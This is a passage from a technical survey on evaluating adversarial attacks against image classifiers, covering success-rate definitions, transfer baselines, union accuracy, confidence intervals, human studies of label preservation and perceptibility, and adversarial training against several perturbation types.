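Reznik and colleagues' Swin-L has 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Out of 1,000 pictures, the results are:

| Outcome | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Misclassified before the attack | 203 |
| Classified correctly before the attack, misclassified under it | 174 |
| Classified correctly both times | 623 |

The network misclassified 203 of the 1,000 pictures before the attack. The attack broke 174 of the other 797, or 21.8%, which raised the total misclassified to 377, or 37.7%. Both percentages appear in papers as the attack success rate. Cinà and colleagues divide by all pictures, so under their definition an attack with a budget of zero already has a success rate of 20.3% on this network. Shirian and colleagues count only pictures that the network classified correctly before the attack.

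If c is the clean accuracy and e the share of all pictures misclassified under attack, the success rate among correctly classified pictures is

s = (e − (1 − c)) / c.

The formula assumes that the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one. An attack can do this by accident in a transfer test, so comparing the predictions image by image is safer.

The distinction matters most when success rates are low. Kouni and colleagues report transfer rates between RobustBench networks on ImageNet of 30.9% for AutoAttack and 63.4% for the Gabor attack, but these rates may include the targets' ordinary errors. As an illustration, the next table applies both rates to Reznik and colleagues' four networks, on the assumption that the rates do include those errors.

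| Target network | Errors without an attack | Correct pictures broken, at a rate of 30.9% | Correct pictures broken, at a rate of 63.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 29.0% | 2.7% | 48.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 25.3% | 7.5% | 51.0% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 21.2% | 12.3% | 53.6% |
| Swin-L | 20.3% | 13.3% | 54.1% |

On this assumption, most of AutoAttack's 30.9% would be mistakes that the targets make anyway. Correcting for them would widen the Gabor attack's lead from about twice AutoAttack's rate to at least four times. It would also mean AutoAttack's images had hardly transferred, which raises doubts about using AutoAttack as the baseline.

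### Is AutoAttack a fair baseline for transfer?

The margin by which a network picks the wrong label matters a great deal when attack images are transferred to another network, but not in a white-box test, which is AutoAttack's intended use. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack, which controls this margin with a number κ, the amount by which the wrong class's score should exceed all others. With κ = 0, any misclassification is enough. Images made on an undefended network transferred to another ordinary network every time once κ reached 20, and to a network defended by defensive distillation once κ reached 40.

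*TREND* (2020) reports the same effect. Adversarial images made with PGD transferred better than those made with DeepFool or with the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 0. The last two attacks tend to stop at images that the source network misclassifies with low confidence, and whose perturbations suit only that network. Raising κ improved transfer but required larger perturbations. Images from FAB, AutoAttack's minimum-norm component, would probably transfer poorly for the same reason.

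A bigger problem is that AutoAttack's standard code returns the original picture, unaltered, if none of its four attacks fools the source network or if the source had already misclassified the picture. With Swin-L as the source, only 174 of 1,000 pictures would be altered, and the other 826 would reach the target unchanged. If the target misclassified a quarter of those 826, the transfer rate over all 1,000 pictures would be only 38%, even if every altered picture fooled it. PGD-style attacks such as the Gabor attack normally return an altered picture whether or not it fooled the source.

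If Kouni and colleagues used AutoAttack's output unmodified, this could explain much of the gap between its transfer rate and the Gabor attack's on defended networks. It would also explain why doubling the budget raised AutoAttack's transfer rate so much, because with a larger budget AutoAttack fools the source network on more pictures and so leaves fewer unaltered. It cannot explain the gap on ordinary ImageNet networks, where AutoAttack fools the source on nearly every picture but transferred less than half as often as the Gabor attack.

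A fairer baseline would be PGD or Auto-PGD with a loss that keeps widening the margin, returning the highest-loss image even when it doesn't fool the source network. Carlini and colleagues recommend using a source as similar to the target as possible, or attacking several sources at once. Fourier PGD avoids AutoAttack's problem but transferred hardly better than AutoAttack between defended networks, so a badly chosen baseline probably doesn't fully explain the Gabor attack's lead. The plain L2 control would still be needed.

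### Average, worst attack and union

An evaluator who runs several attacks can summarise the results in at least three ways. They can average the accuracies, report the lowest one, or report union accuracy, which is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly under every attack. The table shows three invented networks that each classify all 100 test pictures correctly without an attack.

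| Network | Pixel attack | Warping | Recolouring | Average | Worst attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 30% | 70% | 30% | 28% |

Network A fails on the same 40 pictures under all three attacks. Network B fails on a different 30 under each attack, so it classifies only 10 pictures correctly under all three. B has the best worst-case score and shares the best average with C, but it has the lowest union accuracy. An evaluator cannot calculate union accuracy from the separate accuracies, and so has to record the result for every picture and every attack.

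When several attacks search the same set of changes, union accuracy is the right measure, because a picture is vulnerable if any attack finds an adversarial version of it. AutoAttack combines its four component attacks this way. Carlini and colleagues recommend union accuracy in general, and warn against saying that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y when the attacks differ in strength.

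Scoring attacks that allow different kinds of change takes more judgement. Union accuracy measures how the network does against someone who can choose between warping and recolouring for each picture. Adding an attack can never raise it, so union accuracies from two studies are comparable only if both used the same attacks. An average such as UA2 describes performance over a range of threats, but a high score against easy attacks can hide a serious weakness. Scionis and colleagues found uneven performance even across pixel norms, with the best of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity coming 16th under L2. It is best to publish the accuracy against each attack along with the union accuracy.

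### Sample size and confidence intervals

For an accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen pictures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 60% accuracy, this is 9.6 percentage points for 100 pictures and 1.4 for 5,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an attack fails on all 50 pictures in a test, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which Shirian and colleagues use, runs from 0% to about 7% in this case, so the attack could still succeed on about one picture in 15.

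Comparisons between attacks are more precise when both use the same pictures. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures, the first attack alone succeeds on 60, the second alone succeeds on 30, and both have the same result on the rest. The first attack's success rate is 3.0 points higher, with a margin of about 1.9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With two separate samples of 1,000 pictures and success rates near 40%, the margin would be about 4.3 points, and the same difference would be inconclusive. Shirian and colleagues calculate intervals for such differences by repeatedly resampling the pictures, keeping each picture's two results together.

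Repeating an attack with new random seeds measures how consistently it behaves on the chosen pictures and networks, not whether the results would hold for others. Kouni and colleagues, for example, ran each experiment at least ten times and found little variation. Averages over pairs of networks also depend on which networks were chosen. Four networks give 12 source–target pairs, but each network appears in six of them, so the 12 results are far from independent, and one unusual network can affect half of them.

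### What to report

A reader can judge and repeat an evaluation if it states:

- the allowed changes, the budget and its units, and what the attacker knows about the network;
- the implementation and version of each attack, with its loss, number of steps, step size and restarts;
- the number of forward and backward passes per picture, the running time, and what happened when the number of steps doubled;
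- the checks for gradient masking and any changes made to suit the defence;
- the number of pictures, how the evaluator chose them, and the clean accuracy on those same pictures;
- which pictures the success rate counts and, for transfer, what the attack returns when it fails on the source;
- the accuracy under each attack, the union accuracy and confidence intervals, with results for every picture available to download.

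## Checking with people that the picture still looks the same

An attack's success rate counts every altered picture that the network mislabels. But if the attack has changed a cat so much that people see a dog, "dog" is the correct label and the picture should not count as a success. Neither a pixel norm nor a similarity score reliably rules this out, so an evaluator has to show the pictures to people.

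The evaluator can ask people what a picture shows, which tests label preservation, or whether anyone has altered it, which tests invisibility. A picture can pass one test and fail the other. A blue banana is still a banana, but it looks altered. If an attacker skilfully replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, the photograph may look untouched, but "goldfinch" is no longer correct. Every adversarial example has to preserve the label, but invisibility matters only when the attacker also has to get past a person, such as a moderator who looks at uploaded pictures.

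### How a label can change inside a norm ball

Anyone who measures robust accuracy inside a norm ball assumes that every picture in the ball keeps its label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed how this assumption can fail. For a picture x with label y, let r(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives the picture a different label in people's eyes:

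r(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : people see a class other than y in x + δ }.

Training with a budget above r(x) teaches the network to assign the label y to pictures that people would now label differently. Tramèr and colleagues call a picture an invariance adversarial example when the change to it alters people's label but not the network's. A budget below r(x) avoids this problem but leaves the network unprotected against harmless changes larger than r(x).

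Harmless changes to a picture are common. In one ImageNet illustration, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A network that ignored every change of that size would still label the pineapple "goldfinch".

A better distance measure cannot fully solve this. If some distance always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, anyone could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled one. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem. This argument applies to SSIM and LPIPS as much as to pixel norms.

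Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, where networks can resist large pixel changes. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the closest digit of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used that digit to alter the original within an L-infinity budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The table shows the share of altered digits for which at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

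| L-infinity budget | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One of the networks came with a mathematical proof that its accuracy would stay at 87% or more under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits the program altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, hardly better than the 10% expected from guessing. The proof is correct, but it is about accuracy measured against the original labels, which no longer fitted many of the pictures.

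Adversarial training made this kind of error more common. Among the program's digits whose label had changed at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, while a network trained with PGD at 0.3 agreed on none. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large changes that leave a network's answer the same, calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against them. The MNIST results suggest that it can hurt when the budget is large.

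### Changed labels at the usual photographic budgets

A budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 that researchers usually allow on CIFAR-10, but even 8/255 changes how people label some images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on their WideResNet-94-16, which has since led the RobustBench ranking. Under attack, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of those images and then the clean ones. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

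On average, the three people correctly labeled 64% of the attacked images, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, more than a quarter of the network's errors. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and the rest showed no clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

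Three raters from one team are too few for a precise estimate, and some of the 727 images may have been hard to recognise before the attack. The result still matters for comparing attacks, because published robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 already include some pictures whose label has changed. A structured attack should not have to meet a standard that competing norm-bounded attacks do not meet.

People are more likely to see a different category when the perturbation is computed against a robust network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet photographs by an L2 distance of up to 30, or about 20 levels per pixel value. Participants saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. Perturbations computed with an ordinary network hardly changed their answers. When the network had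 been adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers were no longer the original category. When the perturbation targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

These changes were ten times the training budget, so they do not show that labels change at the usual L2 budgets, but they do show that a label check has to use pictures made against the defended network itself. An attack may fool a robust network by drawing part of another object, and a check on pictures that fooled an undefended network would miss this.

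*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives an informal example of attacks within 8/255 changing what people see. A lecture audience looked at two attacked pictures and chose from a short list of labels. Most people called a house a road and a sea a mountain, as the attacked network had. Two selected pictures are not enough to estimate how often this happens. Fort also found that an earlier attack on the same defence had exceeded its limit by mistake. Each round started from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so changes meant to stay within 8/255 could grow to 160/255. Evaluators should measure the total change from the original in every picture before showing it to anyone.

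Once people have labelled a sample of the altered pictures that fooled the network, the attack's success rate can be multiplied by the fraction they still gave the original label. If an attack fools the network on 60% of pictures, and people still give the original label to 90% of those, 54% of the pictures are adversarial examples. The same people should also label unaltered pictures, because they make some mistakes on those too.

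### People also notice norm-bounded changes

Attentive viewers can see many norm-bounded perturbations at the usual budgets, although papers often describe them as imperceptible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey of 330 people. Each person judged five versions of each of ten bird photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, one unaltered and four with L-infinity perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants did poorly on the smallest changes, but they identified most of the pictures altered by 4/255 and more than 80% of those altered by 8/255.

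Laidlaw and colleagues' study showed each picture for one second, and the detection rates were 11% and 39%. The survey also began with examples of strong and faint perturbations, so participants knew what to look for. A detection rate therefore means little without the viewing conditions and the instructions. To find out whether a structured attack is more visible than PGD, an evaluator has to test both in the same way.

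### A definition that includes human ratings

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, built a standard procedure for testing whether altered pictures pass as real. It is for what they call unrestricted attacks, which have no limit on the pixel norm. Their definition starts from a picture x that has exactly one correct label, which the network f gets right. An altered picture x′ is then an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

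- The label that people most often give to x′ is the one they most often give to x.
- The network's answer f(x′) is a different label.
- People rate x′ as about as real as an original picture: |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating, E is the average and Δ is a tolerance.

The last condition compares altered pictures with the collection they came from, not with an ideal photograph. ImageNet contains many old, blurry or badly lit photographs, so an altered picture that looks no odder than those can pass.

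Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with L-infinity adversarial training, at the time the most robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench at 4/255. They selected 2,966 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, with no more than three per class. Each shows a single ImageNet object and no obvious editing such as a watermark, and the network classified each one correctly with high confidence. They then ran six attacks on every photograph and showed the raters the altered pictures that fooled the network.

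The raters were 346 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies. Each took part in only one of six experiments, one for each attack. They first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six practice pairs, and the researchers removed anyone who failed two of six attention checks. Each person then rated 50 original and 50 altered photographs, one at a time, on a five-point scale:

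| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −2 | Definitely modified |
| −1 | Probably modified |
| 0 | Unsure |
| +1 | Probably real |
| +2 | Definitely real |

The computer chose the photographs at random, so a participant might not see both versions of the same photograph. This made the task harder than a side-by-side comparison and closer to coming across a single altered picture. The five-point scale also let participants rate a mild suspicion differently from a firm conviction, which a yes-or-no answer would not allow.

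### Testing for equivalence

The usual statistical test measures the evidence against the assumption that two averages are equal. If the ​result is not significant, the averages may be equal, or the study may have been too small to detect the difference. A researcher who treated "no significant difference" as proof that an attack is invisible could make any attack pass by recruiting very few people.

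An equivalence test starts by assuming that the average ratings of original and altered pictures differ by more than a set margin, here 0.2 points. The attack passes only if the data rule this out. Fazlija and colleagues use two one-sided tests, one to check that the originals are not rated more than 0.2 points higher and the other to check that the altered pictures are not. At the 5% level, this means the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

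Suppose the originals score 0.1 points higher. In a small study with a standard error of 0.1, the interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.26. The difference is not significant under the usual test, but the attack fails the equivalence test because the true difference could exceed 0.2. In a larger study with a standard error of 0.05, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. The difference is now significant under the usual test, but it is small enough for the attack to pass the equivalence test.

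The margin of 0.2 comes from a simulation. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments and calculated each group's average rating of the original photographs. In the experiment with the most variation, these averages ran from 0.75 to 1.11, or nearly 0.2 on either side of the middle. The margin is therefore based on how much ratings vary from group to group, not on evidence that people would overlook a difference of 0.2 points. A study of an attack that came close to passing would need a better justification for it.

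### Three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks

Three of the attacks change colours:

- SemanticAdv (SemAdv) converts the picture to a colour space that separates hue, saturation and brightness. It shifts hue and saturation and leaves brightness alone, making up to 1,000 attempts. The results often look slightly grey.
- cAdv divides the picture into segments and takes colour hints from it. It then feeds changed hints to a colourisation network, which repaints some of the segments. This tends to leave distinct patches of colour.
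- Natural Color Fool (NCF) also divides the picture into segments. It recolours each one using the range of colours found in a large collection of photographed scenes, and searches for a combination that fools the network. Strong colouring often covers the whole picture.

The other three use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step until a picture emerges:

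- DiffAttack (DA) converts the picture into the generator's compressed internal representation, or latent, and adjusts that until the decoded picture fools the network. To keep the layout intact, it limits changes to the generator's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to one another and to the text prompt. It mostly alters edges in the background, and can leave textures too smooth or garble writing.
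- AdvPP treats the attack as drawing a picture at random from a product of two probability distributions. One favours pictures to which the network gives a chosen wrong label, and the other favours pictures that keep the meaning of the original. It slightly sharpens edges and distorts the background.
- ACA also works on the latent, moving it in directions that should still decode to plausible pictures. Computing exact gradients through all the generator's steps takes a great deal of work, so ACA approximates them. It produces an entirely new picture that only vaguely resembles the original.

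### Success rates and realness ratings

The table gives each attack's success rate on the 2,966 photographs and the average ratings from its experiment.

| Attack | Success rate | Altered pictures | Original pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
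| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. Failing does not by itself prove a difference, but the smallest difference is more than five times the margin, so the choice of margin hardly matters. NCF was by far the most successful attack, and its pictures looked the most obviously altered. AdvPP's pictures looked the most real, but the attack fooled the network on only about one photograph in twelve.

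AdvPP and ACA also made people doubt the original pictures, which scored well below the 0.9 to 1.0 of the other four experiments. Participants also took longer, about 23 minutes on average compared with 18 or 19 in the others. Because an attack can make the originals look less real by comparison, the difference between the average ratings of the original and altered pictures is a better measure than the rating of the altered pictures alone.

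The experiments are less comparable than they look in the table, because people rated only pictures that had fooled the network. AdvPP had 241 such pictures, probably ones that needed little change, while NCF's came from nearly the whole collection. AdvPP might look worse if it had to succeed on harder photographs, and NCF might look better on the photographs where AdvPP succeeded. Rating only photographs on which every attack had succeeded would remove this difference.

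Each attack also ran with only one set of settings, which its designers had chosen for attacking ResNet-50 networks without this defence. A gentler version of NCF would fool the network less often, but its images might look more natural. The table therefore gives one point on each attack's trade-off between success and realness, and an attack that failed here might pass with other settings.

Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which makes its pictures on several other networks and searches for the smallest change that transfers. Only 108 of the 2,966 pictures (3.6%) fooled the defended ResNet-50. Participants gave them an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.49 for the originals, so this attack failed as well. No norm-bounded attack went through the same procedure, and given the survey of bird photographs, PGD at 4/255 might well have failed too. The ratings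 are therefore not evidence that attacks without a pixel norm are more visible than attacks with one.

### The label that nobody checked

Participants rated how real a picture looked but were not asked what it showed. The study therefore measured attack success and imperceptibility but assumed label preservation, the first condition in the definition. This assumption is reasonable for the colour attacks, which leave outlines in place, but doubtful for ACA, which replaces the picture and often draws the main object abstractly.

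Results on other networks add to the doubt. Fazlija and colleagues tested four networks without adversarial training on the pictures that had fooled the defended ResNet-50. These networks classified about 99% of the originals correctly but only 27% to 36% of ACA's pictures. Of the pictures that people had rated, more than half of ACA's fooled all four networks, compared with 4% of NCF's. This may be because ACA's pictures transfer very well, or because many of them no longer show the original object. Asking people to name the object would settle the question, and would take little more effort than asking how real the picture looks.

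### Automatic scores compared with human ratings

A full study costs about £215 per attack, so researchers would like to replace the raters with a computed score. Fazlija and colleagues tried three kinds. The first compares the whole set of altered pictures with the whole set of originals, using features from a neural network. The second, which includes SSIM, LPIPS and a newer score called TOPIQ, compares each altered picture with its own original. For the third, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the participants' instructions and had it rate each picture on the same scale.

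Each attack earns points for its rank on each of eight automatic measures, and the combined score in the table is the total, out of 40. The last column shows how closely TOPIQ's ordering of an attack's pictures matches people's ordering, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Attack | Human rating | GPT-4o rating | Combined score | TOPIQ's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
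| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 21 | 0.46 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 19 | −0.06 |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 31 | 0.13 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 21 | 0.27 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 17 | 0.10 |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 11 | 0.14 |

The combined score puts NCF first, although people found its pictures the least convincing, and puts AdvPP and ACA last. Part of this reversal may come from differences in the number of pictures per attack. One of the eight measures, the Fréchet distance, compares the average and spread of features in two sets of pictures, and tends to be too high when one set is small. The two attacks with the fewest successful pictures, AdvPP and SemAdv, have the largest distances (1,865 and 1,329), and NCF, with the most, has the smallest (147). An evaluator who uses such a measure should score the same number of pictures from each attack.

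Scores that compare single pictures avoid this problem, but they did not do much better. TOPIQ, the most consistent of 15 such scores, agreed moderately with people only for SemAdv. SSIM had the lowest correlation of the 15 for that attack, at 0.07. Noisy ratings explain some of the weak results, since the NCF pictures in the comparison averaged fewer than two ratings each. They are a poor explanation for AdvPP, where each picture had about ten ratings and the best correlation was still only 0.10. A high SSIM, such as those Kouni and colleagues report for their example pictures, is therefore weak evidence that people would accept a picture as unaltered.

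GPT-4o came closer to the human ratings and cost less than five dollars per attack. It rated 96% of the originals positively and 95% of NCF's pictures negatively. But it rated only 29% of AdvPP's pictures negatively, so it was least reliable on the attack that people also found hardest. A researcher can use a model like this to weed out plainly visible attacks before paying for raters, but people still have to check any attack whose pictures it accepts. Newer models may do better, and the more than 34,000 published ratings make this easy to test.

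### One target network and online raters

All six attacks had to fool the same robust network on photographs that it had classified with high confidence. This probably required larger changes than an ordinary network or a random sample of photographs would have. Fazlija and colleagues suggest this is one reason the pictures looked worse than those in the attacks' own papers. They also found almost no relationship between how real a picture looked and how many of the four undefended networks it fooled. But those pictures all came from attacks on the one ResNet-50. Measuring how visible the attacks are against another defended network would require new pictures and new ratings.

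The raters worked at home on screens of varying size and quality. They were young, with a median age of 29, and many lived in South Africa. All had reported normal colour vision, but a surprising number failed the colour-blindness test, in some cases because they never used the option "I don't see a digit". The raters also knew that some of the pictures were altered and had just practised spotting them. People who are not looking for alterations would presumably notice less. These limitations are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a full rating point, which remained in every age group and for both sexes.

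### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

A label check can also start without an original photograph. Reznik and colleagues generated pictures on which two robust networks gave different answers and asked people which answer was right. They used the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks described earlier and BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. For each picture they assigned one class to each of two networks, for example "lion" to one and "race car" to the other, and searched for a generator input x that minimised

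−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x),

where p₁(A | x) is the probability that one network gives to its assigned class A, and p₂(B | x) is the probability that the other gives to its class B. If both probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about 0.2. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.1, it is 2.3, so the search succeeds only when both networks are confident. It tries many inputs and keeps adjusting towards the better ones without using gradients, and gradient masking therefore cannot mislead it.

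With eight classes, there are 56 ways to assign two different classes to a pair of networks. Three pictures for each assignment and each of the six network pairs made 1,008 in total. Sixty participants from Prolific saw 168 pictures each and chose between the two labels, with no time limit, so every picture received ten judgements. The table shows how often different predictions matched an individual participant's choice.

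| Prediction | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made to target that network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four networks | Made with two of the other networks | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | All | 60.7% to 73.2%, mean 67.3% |
| Another participant | All | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | All | 85.9% |

On the pictures that targeted each network, a participant's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. People mostly agreed on what these pictures showed, so the networks' low scores are not due to the pictures being unrecognisable. Even when all ten participants gave the same answer, the targeted network gave that answer only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

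Agreement averaged over the four networks has to be about 50%, however good or bad they are, because the two targeted networks always give opposite answers and every human choice matches exactly one of them. The informative result is that no network stood out. A network that shared people's category boundaries would have scored far above the others. When simulated choices followed one network's preferences, that network reached 85% to 88%. With real participants, no network matched more than 57.9% of the choices when paired with any other.

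The 17 other networks, all from RobustBench, were not used to make the pictures, so their average is not forced towards 50%. Their mean agreement with individual participants was 67.3%, 14 points below the agreement between participants. This is the stronger evidence that robust networks and people draw category boundaries in different places. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose pictures that robust networks disagreed about.

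Reznik and colleagues state that their results do not show a failure of robustness under the norm-bounded threat models used in training. Adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only near natural photographs, and the generated pictures did not have to be near any. The results also do not contradict Gaziv and colleagues, since a robust network can share some of people's sensitivities and still categorize many pictures differently than people do.

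Robust accuracy may be a poor guide for structured attacks that go just as far outside the norm ball. Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between accuracy under PGD and agreement with people among the 17 networks, but with so few networks they could easily have missed a moderate one.

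## Training networks on structured attacks

The formula for adversarial training doesn't specify which changes to an image are allowed, and most defended networks are trained on changes bounded in a single pixel norm. If the same method also works with a wider set of changes, the weakness to structured attacks comes from the narrow set rather than from adversarial training itself. Researchers have widened the set by training on several attacks at once, or on any change within a fixed perceptual distance of the original image.

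If nobody has attacked a defence using knowledge of how it works, the defence may only be masking its gradients. A good score may also mean only that the network has learned the attacks used in training, unless the tests included other types of attack.

### Several attacks at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two losses for a network that should resist n kinds of change. If Lᵢ is the loss on the version of a training picture made by attack i, the network minimises either

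max(L₁, …, Lₙ) or (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n.

The maximum loss trains the network only on the most damaging version of each picture, which suits a defender who cares about union accuracy. The average loss trains it on all n versions. Both require the developer to run every attack on every picture, so the computation grows in proportion to n.

The table shows union accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two pairs of attacks. The L-infinity budget was 4/255, and the spatial attack could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. For each pair, the last row gives the accuracy that a network trained only on the harder attack reached against that attack. A single network could exceed this figure on the pair only if it beat the specialized network on the harder attack.

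| Training | L-infinity and L1 | L-infinity and rotation with shifting |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Average loss | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Maximum loss | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Limit set by specialists | 66.2% | 71.0% |

Most of the weakness to rotation therefore came from not training on rotated pictures. The remaining gap of about five points comes from training one network to resist both attacks. Both jointly trained networks classified all their training pictures correctly, so the gap appeared only on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they could not learn features that withstand both attacks.

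### Why a trade-off can be unavoidable

They also proved that for some data no classifier can resist two attacks at once. In their example, each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. Each weak feature is random noise shifted slightly, by η, towards the label.

Suppose an input has one strong feature, with a value of +1 or −1, and 10,000 weak features that each lean toward the correct label by 0.02 on average, with noise of standard deviation 1. The sum of the weak features has the right sign about 98% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can reverse the average lean of every weak feature, which makes the sign of the sum wrong about 98% of the time but barely changes the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can change the sum, which averages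 200, by only 2.

A classifier cannot be robust to both attacks by relying on the strong feature, the weak features, or any combination of them. If an input's strong feature points to +1 and its weak features point to −1, it may be a +1 after the L-infinity attack or a −1 after the L1 attack, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always predicting the same class.

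A similar result holds for L-infinity changes and rotation. If the features form a grid, a rotation can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. A classifier that ignores the positions where the strong feature could be has to rely on features that small pixel changes can reverse. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such data are much simpler than photographs. On CIFAR-10, the trade-off was only a few points.

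### Mixtures and masked gradients

A network that resists two attacks separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by splitting the allowed perturbation between two attacks, for example by allowing half the rotation and half the pixel change. This lowered the accuracy of the network trained with the maximum loss from 65.7% to 56.0%, although neither part exceeded the limits used in training. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

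Their MNIST results show why it matters to know how a defence works. Networks trained against L-infinity changes of 0.3 learned filters that ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the gradient with respect to them is zero. An L1 or L2 attack may raise a single pixel far above the threshold, but PGD has no gradient to follow towards that change. A network trained on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together learned the same thresholding and appeared robust to all three, but attacks that use no gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. Training on PGD can thus favour gradient masking, even when nobody designed the network to do it.

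### Perceptual adversarial training

A list of attacks always leaves something out. Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the list with a single set, which contains every picture within an LPIPS distance ε of the original:

minimise over θ the average of { the maximum over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) }.

They chose LPIPS because it assigns fairly similar distances to pixel changes, warps and recolourings, whereas an L2 ball would need a very large radius to cover them all.

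The full Lagrangian attack is too slow for training. The training version, Fast-LPA, makes one run instead of five, raises the penalty weight from 1 to 10 during that run, and leaves out the final projection. With ten steps, it needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes per picture when the network measures distance with its own activations. The full attack would need 112 forward and 62 backward passes, while PGD needs ten of each.

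The developer must also choose the network that measures the distance. It can be the classifier itself, in which case the measure changes during training, or a fixed network such as AlexNet, which increases the computation to 31 forward and 21 backward passes.

The table gives clean and union accuracy for the ResNet-50 networks that Laidlaw and colleagues trained. The union covers the L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv attacks on CIFAR-10, and also includes the JPEG attack on ImageNet-100. The networks in the rows marked "all attacks" were trained on every attack in the union, while the perceptually trained networks were not trained on any of them.

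| Training | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, union of five | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, union of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 0.5% | 86.8% | 1.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 85.0% | 4.0% |
| All attacks, one at random | 78.6% | 0.9% | 85.2% | 0.7% |
| All attacks, average loss | not run | not run | 86.8% | 14.7% |
| All attacks, maximum loss | not run | not run | 84.0% | 21.4% |
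| Perceptual, own activations | 72.6% | 32.5% | 82.4% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7% | 25.5% | 71.6% | 27.8% |

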